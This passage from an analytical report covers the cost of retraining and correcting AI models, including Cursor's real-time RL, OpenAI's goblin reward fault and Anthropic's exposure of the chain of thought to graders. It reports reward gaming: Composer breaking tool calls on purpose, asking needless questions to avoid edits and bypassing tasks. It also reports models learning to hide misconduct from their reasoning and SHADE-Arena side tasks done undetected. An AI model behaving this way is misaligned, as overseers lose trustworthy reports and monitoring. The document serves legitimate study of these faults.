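The total and the split are related. If Grok 4's pre-training was no larger than Grok 3's, most of the assumed scale-up is RL, so any error in the scale-up is almost entirely an error in the RL figure. Even the figure in the lowest row is more than 500 times what DeepSeek reported for all of R1's post-training. If Epoch AI's total is roughly right, xAI had reached Amodei's "hundreds of millions" within half a year of his essay.

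### Why tenfold growth has to slow

Two months before Grok 4 came out, Epoch AI forecast that the growth in RL compute between o1 and o3 would soon reach a limit. While RL uses a small part of a developer's compute, the developer can multiply it by moving GPUs from other work. Once RL is as large as the biggest training runs, it can grow only as fast as they do, which was about fourfold a year at the time.

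The table shows how the compute needed for another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning depends on the starting point, with pre-training held constant. Ord gives the first and third results, and the others follow from the same arithmetic.

| Ratio of RL to pre-training before | Ratio after | Total training compute multiplies by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
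| 10 | 100 | 9.2 |

The date of convergence depends on the size of the gap. If the largest training runs use G times as much compute as the largest RL runs, and RL grows tenfold every m months, then

months to convergence = log₁₀G ÷ (1/m − log₁₀4/12)

The second term in the brackets accounts for the largest training runs continuing to grow while RL catches up. Epoch AI used R1 as a stand-in for the RL frontier and assumed m was between 3 and 5. With its estimate of 6 × 10²³ FLOP for R1 and a frontier of 10²⁶ FLOP, G is about 170 and convergence takes 8 to 15 months, placing it in the first eight months of 2026. The lower figure for R1 raises G to about 6,000 and the time to convergence to between 13 and 25 months.

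According to xAI, Grok 4's RL compute matched its pre-training compute before both dates. Closed developers may already have been using far more RL compute than R1 did, which would make R1 a poor proxy for them. Alternatively, xAI may have been counting GPU-hours, by which RL matches pre-training much sooner than it does in FLOP.

### Evidence since the forecast

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training a smaller model. As an illustration, it supposes that GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, and that new reasoning techniques then achieved the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The ratio of post-training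 to pre-training spending would rise from 1 to 10 percent, although post-training spending stayed the same. A rising ratio therefore does not by itself show that repeating the post-training has become more expensive.

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't apply the same training to a model the size of GPT-4.5 because the experiments would have taken too long or used too much compute, and OpenAI was under pressure to release something. Part of the difficulty is that a larger model takes longer to work through each training task. OpenAI has not confirmed this explanation. If Epoch AI is right, time and experiments constrained a new model in 2025 more than the price of the final run did, even though OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion that year. Epoch AI expected post-training to keep growing fast for not much more than another year, and GPT-6 to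 need more training compute than GPT-5.

It is impossible to check whether RL growth did slow to fourfold a year in 2026, because neither the developers nor outside estimators appear to have published the split between pre-training and RL compute for GPT-5, GPT-6, or any recent Claude or Gemini model. In November 2025, Ord guessed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached parity between the two but were probably not far off.

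The indirect evidence is mixed. Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote in January that the leading developers were "laser focused" on scaling RL compute. A month later, an executive at Scale AI, which supplies training data and tasks, told Kantrowitz (2026) that over half of the company's training work involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. However, that figure covers only one supplier's work, and its customers' compute could have changed quite differently.

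More recent evidence suggests that pre-training is becoming more important again. OpenAI published a series of perplexity scores, which measure how well each base model predicts unseen text. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, takes them to mean that base models barely improved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3, with a very large jump by GPT-6.2. Ord suspects that the graph's shape is partly an artifact of the measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it had little held-out text. A return to pre-training is roughly what one would expect once RL was no longer cheap to scale. But better data and methods also lower perplexity, so we can't tell from the series how OpenAI divided its compute.

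### What more RL buys

Developers will pay for larger RL runs only if the runs improve the model enough. Ord argues that the returns are poor, and compares them with those on inference, the computation a model uses when it answers. A reasoning model does better if it can write more before answering, but the developer pays for the extra tokens on every request.

His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published for o1, which plot AIME scores against compute on a logarithmic scale covering about a hundredfold range. Using 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from roughly 20 to 80 percent, while using 100 times as much RL compute raised it from about 33 to 66 percent. The RL line is about half as steep, so climbing from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. In general, multiplying RL compute by some factor raises the score as much as multiplying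 inference compute by the square root of that factor, so a tenfold increase in RL compute has the same effect as about a threefold increase in inference compute.

The o3 launch chart has a similar slope, with a 10,000-fold increase raising the score from about 26 to 88 percent. Ord also finds that o3 matches o1's scores with about a third as many tokens, as his rule predicts for ten times more RL. GPT-5 has the same advantage over o3, which he thinks would fit another tenfold increase. The GPT-5 comparison adds little support, because OpenAI has not disclosed the model's RL compute and Ord is inferring the increase from the rule he wants to test.

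Until 2025, these gains still took little extra training compute. If the step from o1 to o3 raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times pre-training, OpenAI used about 9 percent more compute for an improvement that would otherwise have tripled the cost of serving every request. Once RL compute equals pre-training compute, the same improvement takes 5.5 times as much total training compute, and the next one takes nearly ten times as much. Ord expects perhaps one or two more jumps, from scaling RL 10 or 100 times beyond GPT-5, before cheap RL scaling ends.

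Ord's earlier essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, offers a partial explanation. Late in pre-training, a model can learn about 3 bits of information from each token. In RL with a pass-or-fail score, it learns at most 1 bit from a whole rollout, which may run to 10,000 tokens or, for long agent tasks, a million. These are upper limits, as Ord points out, and some bits are worth more than others. A constant inefficiency would shift the RL line to the right without flattening it, but rollouts that lengthen during training could flatten it. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, compute rises with the square of the steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps.

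Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), a reply to Ord, accepts that more inference is often cheaper for tasks a model can already solve, and that much of the benefit of RL comes from teaching the model to use longer reasoning. But it finds the data limited, because Ord estimates his slopes from a few points on charts from which OpenAI had removed the numbers. (He does cite a later version of the o1 charts with relative values on the axis, which supports his hundredfold range but adds no data points.) OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient when it was such a small part of total costs, and developers have probably improved their algorithms and tasks a good deal since.

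Epoch AI adds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27 percent in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Even with GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell threefold in eight months. The inference costs that worry Ord may therefore be high at first and then fall quickly, though Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks probably overstate the capabilities of smaller, cheaper models.

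The two sides disagree more about the 10,000-fold figure than about the direction of the effect. Ord's estimate describes OpenAI's methods from 2024 and early 2025. Epoch AI gives good reasons to expect better methods but can't measure how much better they are at the frontier. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, also reports that some models now keep improving when they use far more compute on a task than they ever did in training. Developers with such models can improve performance by using more inference compute, without first doing RL on equally long tasks.

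### ScaleRL and the shape of the curve

Epoch AI cites a recipe called ScaleRL as evidence that algorithms matter. Its scores climbed more than twice as steeply as those of the group-based method DeepSeek used. If OpenAI's line had steepened that much, RL would have caught up with inference on Ord's charts. But in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tested the recipe at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. Their study, carried out largely at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total, including 100,000 for a single run on a model with 8 billion parameters.

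The team trained on math problems and set aside 1,000 of them for testing. Every 100 steps the model made 16 attempts at each of the 1,000, and the team recorded the average pass rate. The results followed a saturating curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R is the pass rate after compute C, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling the pass rate approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the pass rate climbs. If B is 1, chosen here for simplicity, the run has made 75 percent of its possible gain at three times C_mid and 90 percent at nine times. Going from 75 to 90 percent therefore takes twice as much compute as reaching 75 percent.

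Ord's straight line may be the middle of such a curve, as he supposes. Near the ceiling, though, ten times more RL would improve performance much less than his rule implies. A longer run doesn't raise the ceiling, but more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, and a larger model also raised it. Most of the other choices the team tested, such as the order of the problems, mainly changed how quickly the run approached the ceiling.

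The early part of a run predicted the rest well. For the 100,000-hour run, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the second half stayed close to the extrapolation. For a larger Llama 4 model, the team fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted the results up to 45,000. It left roughly the first 1,500 hours out of the fits because they were too irregular to help. Some methods that looked better on a small budget ended up worse on a large one, so a team that compares raw scores after a short trial can pick the wrong recipe.

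A developer can therefore try several recipes in short runs, fit a curve to each and choose the one with the best predicted result for the large run. The short runs can add substantially to the total compute. Khatri and colleagues used about three times as many GPU-hours on the rest of their study as on its largest run. But a developer that repeats a run with a known recipe can skip most of the short runs, compare the new run with the old curve and stop early if the repair has damaged performance.

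### The cost of repeating a run

If a correction meant repeating all of Grok 4's RL, then assuming the equal split of GPU-hours, each retraining would cost about $245 million (K in the batching formula) and occupy the whole cluster for 26 days. At the invented rates used earlier (4 new faults a month, each doing $250,000 of harm a month), the best interval between corrections would be 22 months. If each fault did ten times as much harm, the best interval would be 7 months.

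How fast K grows from there depends on which estimate of compute growth is right. If the harm stayed the same and cost rose in proportion to compute, tenfold growth in compute every four months would multiply K by 1,000 in a year and make the best interval about 32 times as long. At Epoch AI's converged rate of fourfold a year, the interval would double.

Ord thinks K should level off after one or two more tenfold increases, because developers would rather spend the money on inference. One such increase from the Grok 4 figure would bring it to about $2.5 billion. His exchange rate also suggests that a developer could repeat the RL more cheaply, at a tenth of its original size, and make up for the loss by letting the model write about three times as many tokens per answer. This could work as a stopgap, but for a widely used model it would soon cost more than it saved, since the leading developers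 already spend more on serving their models than on training them.

If Epoch AI is right that RL is getting more efficient, repeating last year's run should be cheaper this year, which helps a developer that still has last year's model in service. It may not help with the newest model. Amodei argued that companies put efficiency gains in training generally into better models, and spend as much as before or more. If that holds for RL, K for the newest model would depend on the developer's budget.

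ScaleRL makes it easier to predict how well a repeated run will perform, but not whether the repair will work. Its curve predicts the pass rate, which also counts answers that pass by fooling a faulty scorer. A rerun could therefore match the curve exactly even if the fault remained, and the developer would need separate tests to detect it.

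## Cursor's Composer and its five-hour updates

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI agents. Its maker, Anysphere, usually goes by the same name and has trained its own model for the editor, Composer, since late 2025. Composer reads and edits files, runs commands and searches a codebase at a programmer's request. According to Cursor, the version released in May 2026 took several times as much compute after pre-training as during it. In March 2026, Cursor had already described a system that can release new weights every five hours. It would have a strong reason to update Composer rarely if every correction meant repeating all the training done after pre-training.

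Nearly all the figures about Composer come from Cursor, which sells the model and has published little of the data behind them.

### Post-training at 5.7 times pre-training

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the company scaled RL 20 times further than for Composer 1, on the same base model, and that post-training used more compute than the base model's pre-training. The post-training ratio r was therefore above 1. If r was only just above 1 and almost all of the post-training was RL, Composer 1's ratio was about 5 percent, close to that of DeepSeek's R1.

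For Composer 2, released in March, Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 as its base. This is an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. Composer 2.5 followed in May and started from the same Kimi checkpoint. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* puts the share of the model's compute that went into "additional training and RL" at 85 percent. The other 15 percent is presumably Moonshot's own training of the base model, so

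r = 0.85 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 5.7

The 85 percent includes continued pre-training, in which the model goes on predicting the next token in a new body of text, so it is not a ratio of RL to pre-training. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this stage for the previous version. Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 mostly on code, first in sequences of 32,000 tokens and then, more briefly, in sequences of up to 256,000. It then did a short round of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks before starting RL. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, calls the continued pre-training "almost sort of pre-training scale" in *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital.

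If this stage used as much compute for Composer 2.5 as Moonshot's original training did, it would account for 15 of the 85 percentage points, leaving 70 for fine-tuning and RL. The ratio of those two to all next-token training would then be 70 to 30, or 2.3, which is still very high but less than half of 5.7. Cursor has not published the split or said whether it measures compute in FLOP or GPU-hours.

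Cursor trained Composer 2 with the AdamW optimizer (the procedure that turns training errors into weight changes), according to the technical report, but used Muon for Composer 2.5, according to that model's announcement. The change suggests that Cursor repeated the continued pre-training for Composer 2.5. Composer 2 came out 38 days after Composer 1.5, and Composer 2.5 came out 60 days after that, so even the expensive runs did not keep Cursor from releasing a new version every month or two.

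### The five-hour cycle

Composer's main RL runs take place in simulated coding environments. The computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the person giving it instructions is not. Cassano adds that the model can sometimes tell that an environment is fake, and then uses tricks that earn a better reward there. To get around both problems, Cursor also trains on real sessions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of five steps:

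1. The editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint. One cycle collects billions of tokens of these interactions.
2. Cursor's data systems turn the responses into reward signals.
3. The training program calculates from those signals how to adjust all the model's weights, and produces a new checkpoint.
4. Cursor tests the checkpoint for significant regressions. The tests include CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions.
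5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint, and the next cycle collects responses to it.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release four or five checkpoints a day. It serves them through Auto, the setting that lets Cursor choose the model for the user.

The short cycle also improves the training because, as with DeepSeek's V3.2, the model being updated should differ as little as possible from the one that generated the rollouts. If Cursor kept training on old sessions for weeks, it would risk pushing a behavior past the point where it still helped. Jackson and colleagues therefore want to replace the deployed checkpoint and the data as often as they can. In the batching argument, developers try to avoid frequent updates because they are expensive, but here they are partly a technical requirement.

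The method has its own drawbacks. In simulation, a developer can have the model attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts. With a real user, the model gets only one attempt at each request, and the user's reaction depends on much besides the quality of the code. This makes the signal noisy, so each update needs a very large batch of sessions. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that the process was "pretty inefficient", because the training GPUs stand idle for long periods while new sessions come in.

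### Small measured gains

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, in which some users get the new version while others keep the old one. Jackson and colleagues report that the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28 percent more often, that users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and that latency fell by 10.3 percent.

These results are hard to interpret. Cursor doesn't report the number of users, the length of the test or a margin of error, and it's unclear whether the gains came from one update or many. Cursor also doesn't say whether the first two changes are relative or in percentage points. If 10 percent of requests had led to a dissatisfied follow-up, a relative fall of 3.13 percent would bring the rate to 9.7 percent, while a fall of 3.13 points would bring it to 6.9 percent. The changes seem more likely to be relative, since the latency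 figure must be.

The first two measures also resemble the rewards. Part of the reward depends on the model's edits, and the training uses users' responses, so any successful optimization should improve these measures somewhat. That improvement doesn't show that the code became more secure or easier to maintain.

### Two faults in the reward

Real-time RL also taught Composer bad habits, such as making broken tool calls on purpose. A tool call is a formatted request to use a tool, such as one that reads a file or runs a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Suppose a success earns +1 and a failure −1. A task with a 30 percent chance of success then has an expected reward of −0.4, while a discarded example counts as 0. With these rewards, the model does better by breaking the call whenever its chance of success is below half. Cursor fixed this by keeping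 the broken calls and counting them as negative examples. It hasn't said how it noticed the problem.

The other fault involved clarifying questions. Composer could be penalized for a bad edit but not for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, Composer was never penalized for asking too often, and the share of responses containing edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilize the rate of edits, though it doesn't give the new formula.

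Both corrections changed the rule that scored the model's behavior, so the next cycles could train the habit away. Cursor does not mention going back to a checkpoint from before the original RL. However, the updates had only recently created these habits, so they are weaker evidence about faults that a model acquired over millions of rollouts in its main run. Removing a fault may also take more than one five-hour cycle, and Cursor hasn't published how long either habit lasted.

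Jackson and colleagues argue that users make this kind of cheating easier to catch, since people trying to get work done will object to a model that games its score. That is true of faults users can see, but the drop in editing was found through monitoring, and a user who is asked one unnecessary question may answer it without complaining.

For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a method for correcting individual mistakes. A rollout may contain hundreds of tool calls, so one call to a tool that doesn't exist barely affects the final score. Cursor inserts a short hint just before the mistake, such as a reminder of which tools are available. It then uses on-policy distillation, as DeepSeek did for V4, but only on that turn and with the hinted model as the teacher. Ordinary RL continues on the whole rollout. Cursor applied the method to habits ranging from coding style to communication.

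Cursor also adjusts the rewards during a main run. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the team added rewards during Composer 2's RL after the model developed behaviors such as leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments or using the terminal for everything. During Composer 2.5's run, the model found ways around tasks that asked it to rebuild a deleted feature. In one case, it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. Cursor used monitoring agents to find such workarounds.

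### Repeating a run and adding an increment

Cursor can update an expensive model so often because each update starts from the finished checkpoint instead of repeating the earlier training. The checkpoint already contains the results of pre-training, continued pre-training and RL, and the update adjusts it once more. The cost of an update depends on the size of the model, the number of new tokens and the time the GPUs spend processing them.

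Cursor has not published the cost of an update. A rough estimate assumes that one cycle trains on 5 billion tokens and that the model has 32 billion active parameters, as Composer 2 does. Users have already generated the rollouts, so the estimate counts only training, at 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The total is about 10²¹ FLOP, or 1,100 hours on an Nvidia H100 at 25 percent utilization. Idle time would add to this. Cassano says Cursor has tens of thousands of GPUs, so a high estimate could assume that an update occupies 10,000 of them for the full five hours.

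For comparison, the top row of the table is the number of GPU-hours used to pre-train DeepSeek's V3, multiplied by 5.7. This estimate assumes that pre-training Kimi K2.5, which has a similar number of active parameters, took as many GPU-hours as pre-training V3.

| Job | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating all of Cursor's training for Composer 2.5 | about 15 million | $30 million |
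| One update, high estimate | 50,000 | $100,000 |
| One update, training arithmetic only | about 1,100 | $2,100 |

Even if these figures are several times too high or too low, an update costs a small fraction of a repeated run, so the batching formula should use the cost of the update alone. With the high estimate, the best interval between updates is 17 times shorter than if each update repeated the run. Frequent updates can still be expensive in total. Almost five a day would cost about $175 million a year by the high estimate and less than $4 million by the low one.

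Delivering the new weights also takes little bandwidth or time. Composer 2 is about a terabyte, but a single RL step changes it so slightly that the differences compress to a few gigabytes. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which runs the model for Cursor, told Sequoia Capital that sending these differences to a distant cluster usually takes less than a minute and interrupts the service for perhaps 30 seconds. Cursor developed this system for the main RL run and also uses it for the live updates.

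Incremental updates have not replaced large training runs. Cassano explains that real-time RL can't create a model from scratch, because people must already want to use the model before they will give feedback. Reasoning, tool use and new knowledge come from the earlier training. Composer 2 scored 61.3 percent on CursorBench and Composer 1.5 scored 44.2, a far larger difference than any in the A/B results. A developer that wants a much stronger model still has to pay for a large run and may well save some fixes for it, but it can change the weights without waiting for that run.

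### General-purpose models

Other developers can also save by starting from a finished checkpoint, even if their models aren't for coding, but Cursor's short update cycle is harder to copy.

Cassano says that Cursor cares only about software engineering inside its own editor, so the company can accept a Composer update that makes the model worse at poetry or medical questions. A developer of general-purpose models would have to check for such damage in every field where its customers use them. Cursor tests whether the code works, and it has separate evaluations for how Composer handles ambiguous requests, whether it follows instructions, and whether it makes edits when the user only asked a question. These tests cover only what a coding assistant does, and they have to fit into a few hours.

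Composer also gets feedback quickly, usually within an hour of suggesting an edit, and whether the user keeps the edit is a fairly informative signal. Someone who asks a chatbot about a contract or a symptom may not learn for months whether the answer was right. Some coding faults can also go unnoticed, since a programmer may keep an edit that contains a security hole. Rare faults are hard to detect from user feedback too, because something dangerous that a model does once in 100,000 sessions will hardly affect a noisy average. A company wouldn't want users to discover such behavior anyway.

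As agents work for hours before returning to the user, their sessions will take longer to produce a reward, and Cassano says Cursor will have to wait longer between updates. Someone who saw only the longer interval might attribute it to compute costs, but Cursor would be waiting for feedback.

In April 2026 Cursor began a partnership with SpaceX, whose AI unit develops Grok. Cursor said at the time that a shortage of compute was holding its models back, according to Exame's *Cursor vira Grok Build* (2026). The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reported that the two companies were training a model from scratch with 10 to 20 times as much compute as earlier Cursor models. This was presumably Grok 4.5, which came out in early July. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* calls it the first model the company had built for more than software engineering. Cursor was still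 a "soon-to-be subsidiary" when the model came out, as Peers put it in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*. Cursor (2026) announced on August 14 that SpaceX had completed the purchase.

The Grok models have come out as numbered releases with more elaborate testing. For Grok 4.6, released on August 12, the developers went back to a longer supplemental training run and then repeated supervised fine-tuning and RL. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* describes the company's widest set of pre-release tests so far, followed by extensive third-party testing. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a larger base model, a longer RL run on tasks that take many hours, and a model card documenting its safeguard evaluations. None of the three announcements mentions real-time RL, though the Grok models may still use it. Cursor hasn't given cost as a reason for the slower schedule,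 and the broader testing and longer tasks could each explain it.

It is also unclear whether Composer still gets its five-hour updates. Cursor promised in July to keep offering Composer 2.5 and to release more models of its size. The product page for Composer 2.5 mentions several improved checkpoints a day, but apparently only in a summary of the March article. Since then the company has merged its model teams with SpaceX's. It also renamed the editor Grok Build at the end of November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

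Composer may need another large training run, even without a fault to fix, because Cursor may change its base model. Composer 2 and 2.5 each started from a Chinese open-weight model. Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Considers Dropping Chinese AI Models* reports that Anysphere told a congressional inquiry it would explore phasing out such models because of geopolitical risk. With a different base, Cursor could reuse its data, tests and corrected reward rules, but it would have to repeat the continued pre-training and RL, and it would lose the small adjustments accumulated in the old weights.

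## Training flaws found after the run had started

When Composer picked up bad habits from live use, Cursor could change the reward and train them out in the next cycles. A developer that trains in large, separate runs may not find the cause of a fault until it has finished the affected model and begun training the next one. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed such faults in 2026. One was a tendency to use goblin metaphors, and the other, which may matter much more, could have taught models to leave signs of misconduct out of their written reasoning.

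### A reward for goblins

OpenAI's models began using goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors for everyday things. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) collects examples from users, including an answer that called ovens "filthy little goblins." OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a single reward.

OpenAI first measured how often ChatGPT used the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar, and a safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked for both words to be included in the check that followed. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. This didn't look especially alarming at the time. Users and staff noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI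 investigated again.

ChatGPT let users choose a personality, which added instructions to the conversation. The instructions for the Nerdy personality were to be an enthusiastic mentor and undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy responses made up 2.5 percent of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's responses.

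The instructions could explain some of this, but not why the habit grew from one model to the next. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare RL rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts on the same task that didn't. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. In 76.2 percent of the audited datasets, it tended to give higher scores to the outputs with creature words.

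### How the habit spread

The training program applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But all the personalities run on the same weights, so a change that makes a word more likely under one set of instructions can make it more likely under others. OpenAI tracked mentions during training, and they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. As a made-up example, if goblins went from appearing in 1 in 100 Nerdy responses to 2 in 100, they might go from 1 in 8,000 other responses to 2 in 8,000. Few users would notice the second increase, even though it affects nearly all traffic.

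Reused data then spread the habit to later models. Developers often reuse RL rollouts as fine-tuning examples. Some of the high-scoring rollouts mentioned goblins, so fine-tuning on them taught the word directly. The fine-tuned model then used it more often in its own rollouts, some of which could also become fine-tuning examples. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and some with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It did not publish an experiment that separates the effect of reused data from that of shared weights, so it's unclear how much each contributed to the spread.

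The second route complicates a deep correction, because fixing the reward and rerunning the RL would leave the goblins in the fine-tuning examples.

### An instruction in place of retraining

OpenAI fixed the reward and the data, but too late for GPT-5.5. The table shows the sequence of events as far as OpenAI and press reports give dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | OpenAI measures the rise in creature words after launching GPT-5.1 |
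| Mid-March 2026 | OpenAI retires the Nerdy personality, having launched GPT-5.4 |
| Not dated | OpenAI removes the reward and filters the training data, with GPT-5.5 already in training |
| Late April 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 |
| April 28, 2026 | Wired reports an instruction about goblins in Codex |
| April 29, 2026 | OpenAI publishes its explanation |

Retiring the Nerdy personality needed no training and took effect at once. If its former users then saw goblins mentioned as often as other users did, total mentions would have fallen by about two thirds. OpenAI's chart does show a drop for GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.5 never offered Nerdy, yet it used creature words more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality.

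Employees who tested GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the goblins immediately. OpenAI responded by adding an instruction never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or any other creature unless the user's request clearly called for it (reproduced in Willison, 2026). OpenAI describes no such instruction for ChatGPT.

OpenAI's only explanation is that "GPT‑5.5 started training before we found the root cause." This explains how the fault got into the model, but not why it stayed there. OpenAI could have gone back to an earlier checkpoint and trained on filtered data, or added a short corrective run at the end. If it found the faulty reward at about the time it retired Nerdy, it had roughly five weeks before the release. It doesn't mention either option, or cost.

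The harm was probably too small to justify even a cheap correction. OpenAI later published a command that launches Codex without the goblin instruction, for users who liked the goblins. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), newer models began replacing GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT on August 6, about three and a half months after GPT-5.5 came out. If a corrective run had cost $200,000, including testing, it would have paid for itself in that time only if the goblins were costing OpenAI more than $57,000 a month even with the instruction in place. That seems unlikely, unless they were driving away customers.

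The four months between the first measurement and the diagnosis also had little to do with the price of training. OpenAI had the count in November and judged it harmless. It says the habit developed gradually, with no drop in a test score or jump in a training metric to point to a particular change.

It is unknown whether later models lost the habit. Sam Altman joked that GPT-6 would have "extra goblins," according to Mother Jones, but there appears to be no published count for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6. Small tests won't show whether they did, because such tests can miss the habit. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an informal experiment in which each model gave ten one-word answers, all beginning with g. GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times and GPT-5.4 three times, but GPT-5.5 never did, although OpenAI's own traffic showed that it had the habit. With the Codex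 instructions in place, none of the models answered "goblin." Those instructions contain much more than the line about creatures, so this is only weak evidence that the line worked. To find out whether filtering the data worked, OpenAI would need to count words in real traffic again, as it did for GPT-5.5.

xAI used the same kind of stopgap in July 2025, but promised a deep correction to follow. Grok 4 often drew on Elon Musk's opinions when users asked about sensitive subjects, though nothing in its official instructions told it to. xAI added an instruction against this and wrote that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works," as The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025) reports. It gave no date for the fix and no reason for the wait. (Grok's antisemitic posts earlier that month were a different kind of fault. In a statement quoted by Willison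 (2025), xAI traced them to three lines in the chatbot's instructions.)

### Graders that could read the reasoning

The other fault is letting the grader see the chain of thought, the model's written reasoning. Developers and outside researchers use this reasoning to check on the model, because it often contains plans that the final answer doesn't show. Suppose a model filling in a spreadsheet can't find a figure and writes in its reasoning that it will make one up. A grader that sees the reasoning will probably take off marks that a grader seeing only the spreadsheet might give. In later rollouts, the model can recover those marks by finding the real figure or by inventing one without writing that down, and RL reinforces either behavior if it scores well. After enough of this training, the reasoning might look honest while the spreadsheets still contained invented figures.

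For this reason Anthropic and OpenAI try to keep the chain of thought away from the graders. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on April 7 to assess its new model Claude Mythos Preview, discloses that a technical error gave the code that computes the reward access to the model's chain of thought in about 8 percent of RL rollouts. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of STEM tasks. The same error also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

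Exposing the reasoning to a grader does not always affect the score, because a program that only checks whether a number is correct awards the same points whatever the reasoning contains. But in some cases the reasoning went to preference models, which score the quality of a response and could well score it differently if the reasoning states a plan to cheat. Anthropic says it does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons.

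Two of its tests bear on the question, though neither answers it. In one, the team replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did no worse. It was therefore not storing useful information in odd wording that people can't read, but the test can't show what the model left out of its reasoning. In the other, SHADE-Arena, the model tries to complete a secret side task without being detected. In transcripts with long chains of thought, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8 percent of the time, compared with about 0 for earlier models. Anthropic considers this a modest but notable gain in the ability to control what the reasoning contains. The gain might come from the error, or just from Mythos Preview being much more capable.

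Reused data may pass this fault on too. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Anthropic notes that this chain goes back to models that did have some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Developers can't filter this fault out of the data, because nobody can count missing admissions the way OpenAI counted mentions of goblins.

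### What it would have taken to catch the error

Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, responded with *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT stands for chain of thought). Redwood counts three incidents, including the 8 percent error. Before that error, a separate fault had exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01 percent of Opus 4.6's samples, near the end of its training. Anthropic had also exposed the reasoning of the older Claude Opus 4, apparently because it hadn't clearly decided whether to avoid this. Redwood's main complaint is that Anthropic should have changed its process after the first technical error, and that it did not catch the larger one.

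Catching it would have been cheap. Redwood suggests that somebody could have read 100 random examples of what the reward code received. If 8 percent of them contained reasoning, the chance that at least one of the 100 would is

1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.98%

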